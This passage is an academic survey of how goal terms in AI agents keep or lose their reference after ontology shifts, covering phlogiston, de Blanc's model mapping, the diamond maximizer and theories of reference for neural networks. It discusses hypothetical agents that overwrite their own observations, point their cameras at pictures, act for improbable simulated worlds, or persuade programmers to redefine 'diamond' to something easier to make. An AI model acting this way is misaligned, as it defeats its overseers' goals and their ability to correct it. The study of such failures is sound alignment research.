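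The programmers cannot settle by design whether the relation they chose gives them what they want. If they chose it only because philosophers had defended it as the correct theory of reference, they would still have to show that it picks out the things they care about. They could test it on past changes of theory where they can judge the result. A relation would fail if it led the agent to Neptune but sent its probe into the Sun when it was looking for Vulcan. Passing would be less conclusive than failing, because the next ontology shift may not resemble any of the old ones.

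### Why chemists kept oxygen and dropped phlogiston

In *The Persistence of Epistemic Objects Through Scientific Change*, Chang (2011) asks why some objects of research survive serious changes in theory while others disappear after similar ones. Chang thinks that scientists have often been careless about which to keep, and that historians and philosophers have accepted their decisions too readily.

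Oxygen and phlogiston are Chang's main examples. Lavoisier chose the name "oxygen", which means acid-maker, because he thought all acids contained it. He expected chemists to extract it from hydrochloric acid, but that acid contains no oxygen. He also thought that oxygen gas was a compound of caloric and a substance he called oxygen base, and that the heat of a fire came from the caloric in the gas. Gunpowder was a problem for this explanation because it burns without oxygen gas. Chemists gave up these beliefs but kept the word "oxygen".

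*The Hidden History of Phlogiston*, which Chang published in 2010, argues that the phlogiston theory was not clearly worse than Lavoisier's in the 1780s. Chang relies especially on the version that Cavendish proposed in 1784. Cavendish held that inflammable air was water with added phlogiston and that dephlogisticated air was water without its phlogiston. If W is a portion of water, P a portion of phlogiston and M a metal, the two theories describe the same experiments as follows:

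| Experiment | Lavoisier | Cavendish |
|---|---|---|
| Explode the two gases together | hydrogen + oxygen → water | (W + P) + (W − P) → 2W |
| Heat a metal in dephlogisticated air | metal + oxygen → oxide | M + (W − P) → (M − P + W) |
| Heat a calx in inflammable air | oxide + hydrogen → metal + water | (M − P + W) + (W + P) → M + 2W |
| Leave iron filings in water | iron + water → oxide + hydrogen | M + 2W → (M − P + W) + (W + P) |

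Replacing oxygen with W − P and hydrogen with W + P in one of these equations of Lavoisier's leaves it balanced. Cavendish remarked that adding dephlogisticated air to a body amounts to removing its phlogiston and adding water. He thought it would be very hard to decide between the two opinions by experiment, and stayed with phlogiston.

The philosopher Alan Musgrave had argued that chemists were right to change sides after 1783, because only Lavoisier's theory kept producing successful new predictions. Chang replies that Cavendish's theory implied the same results, including the hydrogen that comes from iron filings in water. Chang also doubts that the change was as sudden as most historians have said, and names 24 people, including James Watt and Humphry Davy, who held on to phlogiston, tried to stay neutral or opposed Lavoisier's system on other grounds.

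Chang needs to show only that chemists could have revised the phlogiston theory as heavily as they revised Lavoisier's, not that the phlogiston theory was true. In 1871 the British chemist William Odling proposed that phlogiston was what chemists of the time called potential energy. Others have compared it to electrons. A chemist who identified phlogiston with electrons would have had to give up the idea that a calx contains no phlogiston, because an iron atom keeps at least 23 of its 26 electrons when it rusts. That revision would have been large, though perhaps no larger than removing both the acids and the caloric from Lavoisier's account of oxygen.

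### If keeping a term is partly a choice

The choice would have greatly changed the task of the agent ordered to remove all phlogiston from the air in a room. The agent would have had only a trace of gas to remove if chemists had kept the word as a name for hydrogen, but would have had to tear apart every molecule in the air if they had kept it for electrons. In *The Purloined Referent*, Lewowicz (2009) argues that Lavoisier dropped the word but kept what it referred to, the matter of fire, under the name "caloric". An agent that followed Lavoisier and later replaced caloric with thermal energy would try to cool the air to absolute zero. An agent that went straight from the phlogiston theory to modern chemistry might never consider this, so the order in which an agent adopts its models could affect what it does.

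Scientists can reasonably decide whether to keep a term by asking what will help their future research, but that is the wrong test for a goal, because the programmers already wanted something when they wrote it. If neither the facts about phlogiston nor the facts about the programmers' purposes determine whether the term should survive, then the goal was less fixed than they supposed. It would still rule out the actions that every acceptable choice rules out, but the status of other actions would depend on which choice was made later, and an agent that made this choice itself would be writing part of its own goal.

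The programmers could keep that decision for themselves by requiring the agent to report what it would do with and without the term. This would be easy in the case of phlogiston, where the options are different enough to make it obvious why the choice mattered. It would be harder if the agent regarded its new use of the term as obviously the same as the old one, as chemists did with "oxygen", because it would see nothing to report.

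Chang wants science to have room for more than one system at a time. An agent could likewise keep the phlogiston theory alongside modern chemistry and check its plans against both. Painting the fence would pass both checks. But according to the old theory, the air in the room can still contain phlogiston after all the hydrogen has gone, and the agent would have to decide whether to do more work on the basis of a theory it no longer believed.

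## Goals written in a replaced ontology, 2011 to 2016

Philosophers of science had asked what terms from replaced theories referred to. From 2011, researchers on artificial agents asked what an agent should do when its goal contains such a term. Peter de Blanc proposed a calculation that translates a goal from an agent's old model of the world to its new one by comparing the structures of the two models. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that an agent could go badly wrong even with a goal as simple as making diamonds. He also proposed that, by default, we should go on valuing a thing after we learn what it is made of. Both proposals resemble earlier philosophical accounts of reference and share some of their difficulties.

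### A map from new states to old ones

De Blanc considers models with a finite number of hidden states. Each model consists of a table Tˣ of transition probabilities for each action x, and one table A that gives the probability of each sensor symbol (what the agent's sensors report) in each state. The old model O₀ and the new model O₁ can have different hidden states, but De Blanc assumes they share the same actions and sensor symbols, because these belong to the agent's body.

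The map φ turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states. The new utility function, U∘φ, gives a new state s the average utility of the old states it might correspond to:

(U∘φ)(s) = Σ φ(o | s)·U(o),

where the sum runs over the old states o.

De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. φ should match the models state for state if their structures are identical, and come close to doing so if they are nearly identical. De Blanc therefore adds a second map, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones, and looks for a pair of maps that lets each model simulate the other. To predict the result of an action, the agent can translate its present state into the old model, make the prediction there and translate the result back. The maps are good if this prediction agrees with the new model's.

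De Blanc measures disagreement by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If a model gives each possible result i the probability pᵢ and the indirect prediction gives it qᵢ, the divergence is Σ pᵢ·ln(pᵢ/qᵢ). It is zero if the two agree and infinite if the indirect prediction rules out something that the model considers possible. The best maps are those that minimize the total over all states and actions, in both directions:

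Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

The formula in de Blanc's paper has an extra map in each of the two sensor terms, which makes the table sizes incompatible. The formula here follows the paper's verbal description instead.

### From four places to five

In de Blanc's test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can step left or right, and if it steps into an end wall it stays where it is. Its sensors detect only whether it is at the left end, the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so U is 1 there and 0 everywhere else. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five places.

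De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them in small steps. Its runs settled on several different solutions, so de Blanc took the best of ten. The table shows the resulting map and the utilities that follow from it. The first goal is de Blanc's, and the other two show what the same map does with different goals. Under the last goal, each old place is worth its number, counting from the left.

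| New place | Old place it corresponds to | Stand at the right end | Stand in the third place | Stand as far right as possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.496 | about 2.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

The agent should still stand at the right end, as most people would expect, but the maps lose some information. A step right from the second of the five places leads to the third, but the indirect prediction gives the third place a probability of only 28 percent and the fourth about 72 percent.

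The other goals are less straightforward. One was for the agent to be in the third place from the left in the old corridor, which was also the second from the right. The map sends the agent to the fourth place of five, which is still second from the right, but programmers who had counted from the left would want it in the middle. Had they chosen the second place instead, the map would have kept it second from the left, because it matches the inner places by their distance from the nearer end. This helps to predict what the sensors will report but has nothing to do with why anyone wanted the agent there. For the last goal, the programmers made every step to the right equally valuable, but under the map the four steps are worth 1, ½, ½ and 1.

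Pärnpuu varies the example by putting the agent in the second row of a four-by-four grid, where it can still move only left and right. If the first row turns out to have five squares, the agent can never reach the square farthest to the right. Pärnpuu thinks what the agent would do is not obvious. It has achieved its goal if "the right end" means the end of its own row, but it cannot achieve it if the phrase means the right end of its world.

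### What structure leaves open

De Blanc's method is close to Lewis's. The actions and sensor symbols serve as the vocabulary the agent already understands, each hidden state is defined by its role, and the method chooses φ to give the nearest realization of the old model in the new one. De Blanc also provides a measure of nearness, which Lewis left vague. But this measure gives every state the same weight, regardless of how rarely the agent visits it or whether the goal depends on it.

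The method has no output for reference failure, because φ has to map every state in the new ontology to the old one. If applied to the phlogiston theory, it would translate every state of a room described by modern chemistry into a state with some amount of phlogiston. A large remaining divergence could serve as a warning, but de Blanc does not say how large it would have to be.

Structure can also fail to fix a goal even when nothing has changed. Suppose a coin lies in a sealed box, heads up or tails up, and the agent's goal is to have it heads up. The agent can turn the box over, and the coin with it, or do nothing, but it cannot look inside. A map that swaps heads and tails fits this model as well as one that keeps them the same, since both have zero divergence. Replacing the model with an exact copy could therefore reverse the goal. Field's community, with its own two symbols for the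 square roots of −1, had the same problem.

A causal theorist would say that "heads" refers to the side that somebody originally called by that name. De Blanc's method does not use this history. It would give the same answer whether the builders had taught the agent "water" from samples of H₂O or of XYZ, as long as the resulting models had the same structure. The method is easy to apply because the agent needs only its two models, but it cannot use the historical facts that might break a tie.

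De Blanc called the method ad hoc and noted that it takes too much computation for large models. The paper leaves open what to do if the agent's sensors or motors change, if the two models use time steps of different lengths, or if their states vary continuously. *What's a good ontology?* (2015) describes the method as a preliminary attempt that covers small changes of ontology. De Blanc expected an agent to have many candidate models from the start. The programmers would write a utility function for one of them, and a program would translate it to the others before anyone turned the agent on. The programmers could then check the translations, but only for models that someone had thought to include.

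### A goal about indivisible carbon atoms

In *Diamond maximizer*, Yudkowsky (2015) asks for a program that would make as much diamond as possible if it had unlimited computing power. He chose diamond because the goal seems to need no further explanation, and any remaining failure could not be due to slow computers or the complexity of human values. The definition adds up how long each carbon atom stays bonded to four others, as measured by a clock moving with the atom. A diamond that flies at 0.6c for ten years of laboratory time therefore counts for eight years. A programmer who knew only Newtonian physics would not have known that the definition needed to specify which clock to use.

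*Ontology identification problem*, a page on Yudkowsky's AI safety website Arbital, explains why the definition is not enough. AIXI, the universal agent that de Blanc also discusses, treats every program that predicts its sensor readings as a possible explanation of the world. Some of these programs may model the environment in detail, but there is no general rule for finding the diamonds in such a model. Asking for pictures of diamonds would not help, because the agent could hold pictures up to its own camera.

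Arbital therefore describes a hypothetical agent whose hypotheses are all easy to read. Its programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei. Every hypothesis describes a universe of indivisible atoms and represents each carbon atom by the number 6 and a list of the atoms bonded to it. The agent can measure the amount of diamond in any such universe by counting the 6s bonded to exactly four other 6s.

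In the real world, this agent eventually sees the results of nuclear and quantum experiments. It cannot conclude that atoms have parts, because none of its hypotheses allow for that. The simplest hypothesis left is that an enormous computer, made of indivisible atoms, is simulating quantum physics and controlling what the agent's camera shows. The agent then tries to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside the computer. Arbital does not predict what this would lead it to do, but there is no reason to expect it to make many real diamonds.

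An agent that could believe in quantum physics would behave in the same way if its utility function gave all quantum universes the same value c. If p is the probability that carbon atoms are indivisible, the expected utility of an action a is

p·E[U | indivisible atoms, a] + (1 − p)·c.

The second term is the same for every action, so only the first affects the agent's choice, even if p is one in a billion. For example, the agent would choose an action that makes one gram of diamond only if quantum physics is wrong over one that makes a thousand tons only if quantum physics is right.

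This is the result of strict descriptivism in an agent that maximizes expected utility. Indivisibility is part of the description of carbon, so in a quantum universe "carbon" refers to nothing. A philosopher could stop there, but the agent goes on to act for the sake of the unlikely universes in which the term still refers. If the agent with orders to land on Vulcan worked this way, it would launch the probe on the small chance that Einstein was wrong, instead of reporting that there was no such planet.

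### Agents that never change their ontology

One objection to de Blanc's account is that many agents could never have an ontology shift. If programmers state both an agent's hypotheses and its utility function in one ontology, the agent cannot leave that ontology. It can only become more and more confused or explain its observations in the old terms, as the diamond maximizer does with its enormous computer. On this view, the agent's utility function always stays defined, and the problem is one for the programmers, who will find that the goal no longer has the effect they wanted.

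The objection holds for the diamond maximizer. It does not hold for de Blanc's agent, which has more than one ontology or gets a new one from its programmers. Nor does it hold for agents that learn their models from experience instead of choosing from a fixed list written in one vocabulary. Their programmers cannot know in advance what the model will contain, so they cannot write the goal directly in its terms.

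*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) describes an agent that first learns a model of its environment. The agent then matches a specification from its programmers, such as a name, a verbal description or a set of images, to something in the model, and computes utility from that. Hibbard expects the match to change as the agent goes on learning. If the agent finds no match, it may fail or keep searching.

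Hibbard's first example has an environment of three variables, s, r and v, each true or false. The agent sees s and v. Its utility is 1 when it correctly guesses "the environment variable that is not observed" and 0 otherwise. The values it sees repeat in a cycle of seven. Two true-or-false variables have only four combinations, so they could not produce this cycle on their own. The agent therefore infers a third variable and takes the description to refer to it.

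The agent can also overwrite its own observations to see whatever it chooses. An agent that valued certain observations might do this, but Hibbard proves that this one will not, because it would lose track of r. Each step has a 1 percent chance of an unexpected change, so after 50 steps without looking, the chance of at least one is about 40 percent. Hibbard notes that in an environment without chance, the agent would have no reason to keep watching once it had learned the rules.

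This approach is descriptivist, and the machine does the searching for whatever fits the description. If the agent later adopted a model with two unobserved variables, the description would no longer pick out one thing, and if the new model had none, it would pick out nothing. Hibbard thinks builders will usually know enough about the world to write descriptions that avoid both problems. The history of "caloric" suggests that even experts can't count on knowing enough.

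### Wanting something that only a model contains

In Hibbard's example the goal depends on a hidden variable, as most human goals do. People who want their friends to be happy are not satisfied with just believing it. But they can state the goal only in terms of their own model of the world, whose variables may have no counterpart outside it. The question of what such variables correspond to in the world or in another model is now called the pointers problem.

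The problem arises between a person and a machine as well as between an agent's old and new models. Suppose a physician who believes in the four humors asks a machine with modern medical knowledge to keep a patient's humors in balance. If the machine uses the physician's model, it will predict badly and may bleed the patient. If it uses its own, it will predict well but find no humors to balance. It also can't simply aim to make the physician believe the humors are in balance, because the patient looking pale might be enough to convince him.

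The machine must therefore predict with one model and evaluate those predictions with another, which requires something like de Blanc's map between the two. Natural latents are a later attempt to identify which hidden variables are sure to have counterparts in a different model. Soares's *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* separates learning what the universe is like from learning to achieve complex goals in it. A machine that had completely solved the first problem would still not know what the physician wanted.

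### Finding carbon again, and whether carbon-14 counts

When a diamond maximizer discovers nuclear physics, it seems like common sense for it to decide that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons, plus its electrons. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and says nobody has a formula for it. De Blanc's map might count as such a formula for very small models, but it would be impractical for a model of real chemistry.

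Arbital suggests two ways for programmers to help the agent find diamond in each new model. The first is to write a description of how diamond ought to look and have a program search for a match whenever the model changes. As with Lewis's method, the result depends on how much the description includes. "Things bound to four similar things" also fits silicon, whose crystals have the same arrangement as diamond. A fuller description on the page specifies objects made of six each of three smaller kinds of thing, presumably protons, neutrons and electrons. This rules out silicon, but also carbon-13, which has seven neutrons and makes up about 1 percent of natural carbon.

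The other way is to identify diamonds as the causes of certain labeled pictures, which resembles the causal theory. The agent's hypotheses must then represent what causes what, as in a dynamic Bayesian network, which models how variables influence one another over time. The qua problem recurs because the causes of a photograph include the lamp and the photographer as well as the diamond. Arbital adds that an advanced agent might conclude that its pictures probably come from a simulation run by some distant superintelligence, and whoever ran such simulations could then influence what "diamond" referred to.

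Both methods may produce several candidates. Arbital recommends that the agent ask its programmers about them instead of weighting them by probability, especially if they call for different actions. But "programmer" is a term in the agent's model too. If programmers in that model are made of indivisible carbon atoms, the agent may not be able to find anyone to ask.

Carbon-14 forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon-12 but is heavier because it has two more neutrons. Nobody who knew only about indivisible atoms could have considered whether carbon-14 should count when making diamond, so someone has to be asked. Yudkowsky's definition of diamond includes carbon-14 because it allows any number of neutrons, but Arbital's page on ontology identification treats the matter as an open question about what the agent values. The page compares it to the question of how much to care about chimpanzees.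 Neuroscientists can list which parts of a human mind a chimpanzee has, but that list does not decide whether a being with only those parts matters as a person does.

The samples also do not settle whether carbon-14 counts. Natural diamonds are so old that practically all their carbon-14 has decayed, so an agent trained on them would have no examples of it. Charcoal from a recent fire does contain a little. As with positrons and electrons, the answer depends on what the programmers wanted the diamonds for. The difference between the isotopes hardly matters to a jeweler, but half of any quantity of carbon-14 turns into nitrogen in about 5,700 years, so programmers who wanted a diamond to last a million years should exclude it.

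Under Arbital's proposal, the agent would also treat the boundaries of its goal terms as a historical fact, which agrees with the causal-historical theory. If the boundaries depended on later events, the agent would have a reason to influence them, for example by persuading its programmers to count a crystal that is easier to make as diamond.

A real agent would probably face these problems long before it discovered new physics. It would use different descriptions of an object for different purposes, such as the shape of a wing for aerodynamics and its atoms for chemistry. If it found a more efficient way to represent diamonds, it would have to connect the term "diamond" to the new representation, even though its physics had not changed.

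One reader objects in a comment on the page that the problem comes from the choice of example. The reader argues that everyone already agrees it is hopeless to write a model of the world by hand and specify which part of it is diamond. An agent that had learned the word from experience, on this view, could use the same learning process to work out what it refers to under a new theory. This is a good reason not to write goals by hand. However, Thomson's successors also learned "electron" from experience, and they could not tell from that whether to apply it to positrons.

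### Rescuing what was valued

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* sets out Yudkowsky's general principle that if X turns out to be made of Y, we should by default value Y as we valued X. The name alludes to "saving the phenomena", the rule that a new theory in astronomy must still account for the sunrise.

Yudkowsky's example is heat. Suppose people valued warmth for its own sake and wanted the world to be warm, not just to feel warm themselves. Scientists then find that heat is the disordered kinetic energy of particles. People might despair because the idea of colliding particles doesn't feel warm to them. Yudkowsky thinks they should conclude that warm water is as warm as ever and that they now know what its warmth consists of.

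On this view, someone who says that heat doesn't really exist is making a claim about values as well as reporting a discovery. Physics shows that heat is not one of the basic things in the universe, but no experiment supports the further claim that only basic things can be valuable. Yudkowsky is also clear that the rescue principle is normative, meaning that it concerns what we should value, not what people do or what "heat" refers to.

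Yudkowsky distinguishes three agents. The first has feelings about warmth, has just learned about kinetic energy and is confused. The second has dropped warmth from its values. The third values disordered kinetic energy the way it used to value warmth. The second and third are both consistent, and neither has any reason to become like the other, so the first agent cannot choose between them by seeking consistency alone. Yudkowsky argues for the third by appealing to intuitions that the confused agent still has, such as that it would be silly to end up valuing nothing at all. These intuitions would not persuade an agent that had already dropped the value.

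An artificial agent won't necessarily have such intuitions, so if its programmers want it to rescue its goals, they have to build in the principle beforehand. Putnam's Principle of Benefit of the Doubt has a similar effect, since it lets "electron" still refer despite a mistake in Bohr's description. But Putnam was interpreting what Bohr had said, whereas Yudkowsky is recommending what to care about. Yudkowsky therefore doesn't need the step that Bishop and Stich found missing from arguments about reference, though he still has to defend the recommendation.

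The principle also requires knowing what X is made of. As with Schurz's counterpart for caloric, it matters whether "disordered kinetic energy" means the total or the average per particle. A swimming pool at 20°C has a far higher total than a cup of hot tea but a lower average per particle.

Yudkowsky discusses a harder case, in which people had valued the "heat" of chili peppers and the heat of a fireplace as one thing. By default, both underlying things would inherit the value. On reflection, though, people might decide they had never cared about the two in the same way. The value could also belong to an effect on the body that the two share, since the compound that makes chili peppers hot acts on a receptor in nerve cells that also responds to high temperatures. An agent that valued this effect could provide "warmth" with a drug and leave the house freezing. An agent that valued both kinds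 of heat separately would still need to know how much pepper was worth one degree. Like Field's account of "mass", the principle can identify the candidates but does not determine how to trade one against the other.

In another case, the value itself grew out of a false theory. Suppose people had believed in caloric and had concluded that this fluid made warmth good. They could look for the thing most like caloric, or give up on warmth. Yudkowsky prefers that they go back to the feelings about warmth they had before they heard of caloric and attach those to kinetic energy.

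An artificial agent may have no underlying purpose to go back to. The agent that had to keep the caloric in a tank constant was given only that order, so it could have applied Yudkowsky's advice only if its programmers had also recorded what they wanted the caloric for. Going back is also not always right. Yudkowsky imagines someone who believes in private property and then learns that people constantly exchange atoms with the air. That belief didn't rest on a mistake about atoms, so the person may prefer to keep it and work out what it implies for atoms. Yudkowsky leaves open which explicit beliefs about value an agent should keep.

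### Easy shifts, hard shifts and near misses

Pärnpuu argues that these examples pose different problems and sorts them by difficulty, using ideas from the philosophy of science. The easiest have a bridge law, the philosopher Ernest Nagel's idea of a statement that connects a term of one theory with a term of another. Pärnpuu's example is the molecular theory of heat. The next hardest are cases in which one higher-level thing can consist of many different lower-level things, as pain may involve different brain states in a human and a chimpanzee. The hardest are Feyerabend's incommensurable theories, such as Newton's and Einstein's. Pärnpuu thinks an agent would need some understanding of the theories themselves to handle these, because neither logic nor more data would be enough.

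Separating the cases is useful, but their order is questionable. Heat has a simple bridge law only where classical physics is accurate. Relativity at least supplies two definite candidates for "mass" and a formula for each, so an agent can calculate what each reading would require. Nobody has a comparable list for pain. Pärnpuu may be right that an agent could not choose between the two kinds of mass by logic or measurement, but the agent could describe the choice precisely to its programmers.

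Pärnpuu also reports a 2011 ranking of dangers by the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong. Armstrong saw no danger from an agent that could no longer make sense of the world, and thought this outcome very unlikely. He thought an agent that could still act on completely scrambled values would be very dangerous, though people might notice the change. He thought the most dangerous outcome was a new utility function that resembled the old one but contained many errors, because the change would be hard to detect.

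If that is right, a method that always finds the nearest match could be worse than one that sometimes reports failure. If a diamond maximizer stopped working after an ontology shift, its programmers would know that something was wrong. They might take much longer to notice if it started making moissanite, a crystal of silicon and carbon that even jewelers can mistake for diamond.

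## What fixes the content of an AI system's symbols, 2021 to 2026

We can work out what a goal term should refer to after an ontology shift only if there is some fact about what it referred to before. Programmers who write a goal by hand can explain what they meant, but a neural network develops its internal states during training, and nobody writes down what each one stands for. Metasemantics is the study of which facts make a symbol mean or refer to what it does. For a machine, these might include its training data, its designers' intentions, the role a state plays inside the system, and the way people use the output. According to *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), many theories of mental content rely mainly on information and use. Whether retraining leaves a symbol's old referent in place, gives it a new one, or leaves the two in competition depends on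 which facts fix reference.

### A credit score without a baptism

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) imagine a neural network called SmartCredit, which a bank uses to assess loan applications. SmartCredit classifies Lucie, a customer applying for a mortgage, as high risk. The network has about 150,000 connections, but a list of their weights would not explain why the output is about credit. With different training data, the same initial network could have learned to predict people's politics.

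Cappelen and Dever are externalists, who agree with Putnam that reference depends partly on facts outside a speaker's head. To explain what "high risk" refers to, they start from the causal-historical theory. The original theory does not fit SmartCredit, because nobody pointed at the property of being high risk and named it for the network, and SmartCredit does not intend to use the term as earlier speakers did. They therefore keep the theory's structure but remove the parts specific to humans. Programmers label thousands of old cases "high risk" or "low risk" and score the network's outputs against these labels, and a training program adjusts the weights to improve the score. Cappelen and Dever propose that this process anchors the output to the property of being high risk, as a baptism attaches a name to a baby.

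The proposal leaves several choices open, including whether a programmer's intentions help determine what a network's symbol refers to. Suppose a programmer mistakenly labels three reliable borrowers, A, B and C, as high risk. The labels then fit the property "high risk, or one of A, B and C" perfectly and "high risk" slightly less well. The symbol refers to the first property if the labels alone determine the referent, but to high risk if the programmer's intentions count.

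The scoring rule can matter too. The Brier score averages the squared errors in the network's probabilities, while log-loss averages the negative logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the correct answers. Lower is better on both. Here are the scores of two imaginary networks on 100 cases:

| Probability given to the correct answer | Brier score | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|
| 99 percent in 99 cases, one in a million in the other | 0.010 | 0.148 |
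| 88 percent in all 100 cases | 0.014 | 0.128 |

The first network does better on the Brier score and the second on log-loss, which penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. Cappelen and Dever suppose that SmartCredit makes its confident mistakes about bitcoin speculators, and consider the rule that a network refers to the simplest property that scores well against the labels. With the Brier score, the network might refer to being high risk, and with log-loss, to being either a bitcoin speculator or a high-risk borrower of some other kind. The choice of score could therefore change what the output is about.

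Cappelen and Dever choose between such rules by asking which would give the system's users the most knowledge. If the bank never lends to speculators, the simpler reading is better, because being high risk is a good reason to refuse Lucie and being "high risk or a speculator" is not. This test seems reasonable for a tool that people consult. It is less attractive for a goal term, since two identical agents could have different goals if their users had different policies.

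### Copying, reweighting and retraining

In an appendix, Cappelen and Dever discuss several ways programs can pass on their states without the intentions that link the speakers in Kripke's chain. One question is whether a trained duck detector's outputs are still about ducks after someone emails a copy from Oslo to Austin. In a harder case, programmers turn a detector for Pacific black ducks into one for eiders by using a second program to reweight the network according to a description of an eider's coloring. The new detector usually recognizes eiders, although it never trained on a photograph of one.

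Cappelen and Dever's most useful example for an agent that revises its own model is a cancer detector that keeps adjusting its categories after training until it disagrees with many of the original labels. It may have become better at detecting cancer than the people who wrote the labels. It may instead have found a sounder medical category that cuts across what doctors call cancer, or drifted to some useless combination of features of the blood. The old anchor seems to hold in the first case, but in the second there is a good argument for a new one. Cappelen and Dever think that many such questions have no settled answer yet, and that people may develop stable ways of interpreting these systems over the next hundred years, but an agent ordered to eliminate cancer would have to act sooner.

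They also describe a bank that retrains a default detector to take account of how much money each default would cost. The table applies this to three invented loans:

| Loan | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000, and the borrower defaults | reject | approve |
| $300,000, and the borrower defaults | reject | reject |
| $300,000, and the borrower repays it | approve | approve |

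The record of the network's decisions is the same whether the old anchor holds or retraining has created a new one. Approving the small loan is a mistake under the old anchor but not under the new one, where "approve" means that a costly default is unlikely.

The bank then lets the network experiment, using the bank's overall finances as feedback. One could interpret "approve" to mean that a loan will improve those finances. Cappelen and Dever object that this confuses what the network detects with why it detects it. If a human adviser claimed simply to look for loans that would help the bank, we would suspect the adviser of hiding the real method. Cappelen and Dever conclude that the programmers may no longer know or control what the network is looking for.

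### Whether a language model's words refer

A language model learns mostly by predicting text, so programmers don't label its cases one by one. But the words in its training text have a history of use. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine a student named Luke who has read one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which wrongly credits him with proving that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats this in a text message, his claim is false, because Kurt Gödel proved the result, but it is still about Peano. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, it would not be about anybody.

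Mandelkern and Linzen attribute the difference to history, because Luke got the name from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. A model trained on the same sentence gets the name from the same community. They leave open whether this makes the model part of that community, and argue only that its lack of contact with the world does not prevent it from referring.

Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, replies that history alone cannot determine what a word refers to. It can explain why "water" refers to H₂O and not to Twin Earth's XYZ, since people on Earth never encountered XYZ. But it can't explain why the word refers to H₂O and not to oxygen, since every sample of water contained oxygen, which is a version of the qua problem. Relying on chemists does not help much, because they too encounter oxygen whenever they handle water, and they apply "water" more or less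 strictly depending on the experiment. Ostertag accepts that a model's words could refer if the model had intentions to refer, or if reference did not require deferring to other speakers, but doubts that either condition holds.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that models lack the intentions that meaning requires. "A bat is stuck in the window" can be about an animal or a piece of sports equipment, and they think the speaker's intention decides which. They add that a model encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers in both cases, but this is true only of the first step of processing. Later layers adjust the numbers to the surrounding words, so the model may well distinguish the two. Their stronger argument appeals to Kripke, who pointed out that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is not using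 it to refer to the emperor, even though they got the name from people who were.

The aardvark is also a good test case for retraining. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model by training it further on a smaller set of texts, all about an aardvark called Napoleon. The model's use of the name now has one history that leads to the emperor and another that leads to the animal. If the model has no intentions, Kripke's account gives no way to choose between them. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that a model may belong to many speech communities at once and that this could make the reference of its words indeterminate. Field's partial denotation would then describe the result better than a single causal chain.

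### What training optimized a symbol to track

Teleosemantics is the view that a state's content depends on its function. Its early defenders, such as Ruth Millikan, usually explained functions by natural selection. In a version that suits machines better, a symbol is about whatever some process has optimized it to reflect accurately. This explains why a map is about a city and not the other way around, since mapmakers adjust the map to fit the city.

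Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, apply a similar idea to language models. A model's immediate function, predicting the next token (a word or part of a word), concerns only text. But the model may also acquire functions that involve the world, such as describing things accurately. Coelho Mollo and Millière think fine-tuning on human feedback is an especially promising source of these functions. If so, retraining could give some of a model's states content about the world for the first time. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that reference to things in the world is the kind of grounding that matters here but argues that the problem remains unsolved.

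Teleosemantics can explain how retraining could create a new anchor, but not when the new anchor replaces the old one. If the bank trains its network on a million cases labeled for default and then on ten thousand labeled for costly default, both sets influence the final weights. A teleosemantic account needs a rule for whether the latest training counts, or the longest, or both. Examining the network's internal representations may not settle the question. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that equals 1 when a model's representations have the same geometry before and after fine-tuning. In the deeper layers, the measure fell to between 0.25 and 0.49, yet some of the information the task required, about who did what to whom, was present before fine-tuning. A large internal change therefore need not change what the representations are about. Conversely,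 *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that two models can have similar internal geometry without being sensitive to the same property.

Copied and edited systems raise another difficulty. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) discusses Swampman, an imaginary exact physical duplicate of a person, formed by chance. Swampman has no evolutionary history, so on the classical theory its thoughts are about nothing. The philosopher Nicholas Shea accepts that its states would have no settled content at first. A similar case would arise if random changes to an agent's weights produced the same weights as retraining would have. The two agents would behave identically, but only the retrained one would have a history of optimization to give its goal a referent.

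The theory also suits beliefs better than goals. Training adjusts a diamond detector to match the world, whereas a diamond maximizer changes the world to satisfy its goal. The word "diamond" in the goal probably has to get its content from the part of the agent that recognizes diamonds. If later training makes that part accept moissanite as well, the goal may also change without anyone intending it.

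### Reference earned by causal reasoning

On a neo-descriptivist account, facts inside the system determine what its symbols refer to. The simplest symbols refer only to the system's own sensory states. A symbol refers to something outside the system if the system reasons with it as one reasons about a hidden cause. For example, an agent might predict that covering its camera will change the picture but leave the diamond where it is. Reading its diamond symbol as "the cause of these pictures" then explains its behavior better than reading it as "these pictures". This would distinguish an agent that wants diamonds from one that wants pictures of diamonds. The account also supplies the fixed terms that Lewis's method lacked when an entire world model changes, because the symbols for sensory states keep their referents.

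On this account, a symbol's reasoning role gives it an intension, a rule that determines what it refers to in each possible world. Identical agents on Earth and Twin Earth share the rule for "water", even though it picks out different liquids. If an agent merely discovers that the world differs from what it had thought, it can keep the rule and apply it to its new model of the world. If retraining changes how the agent reasons with the symbol, the rule changes, and the old one no longer applies unless the builders have stored it.

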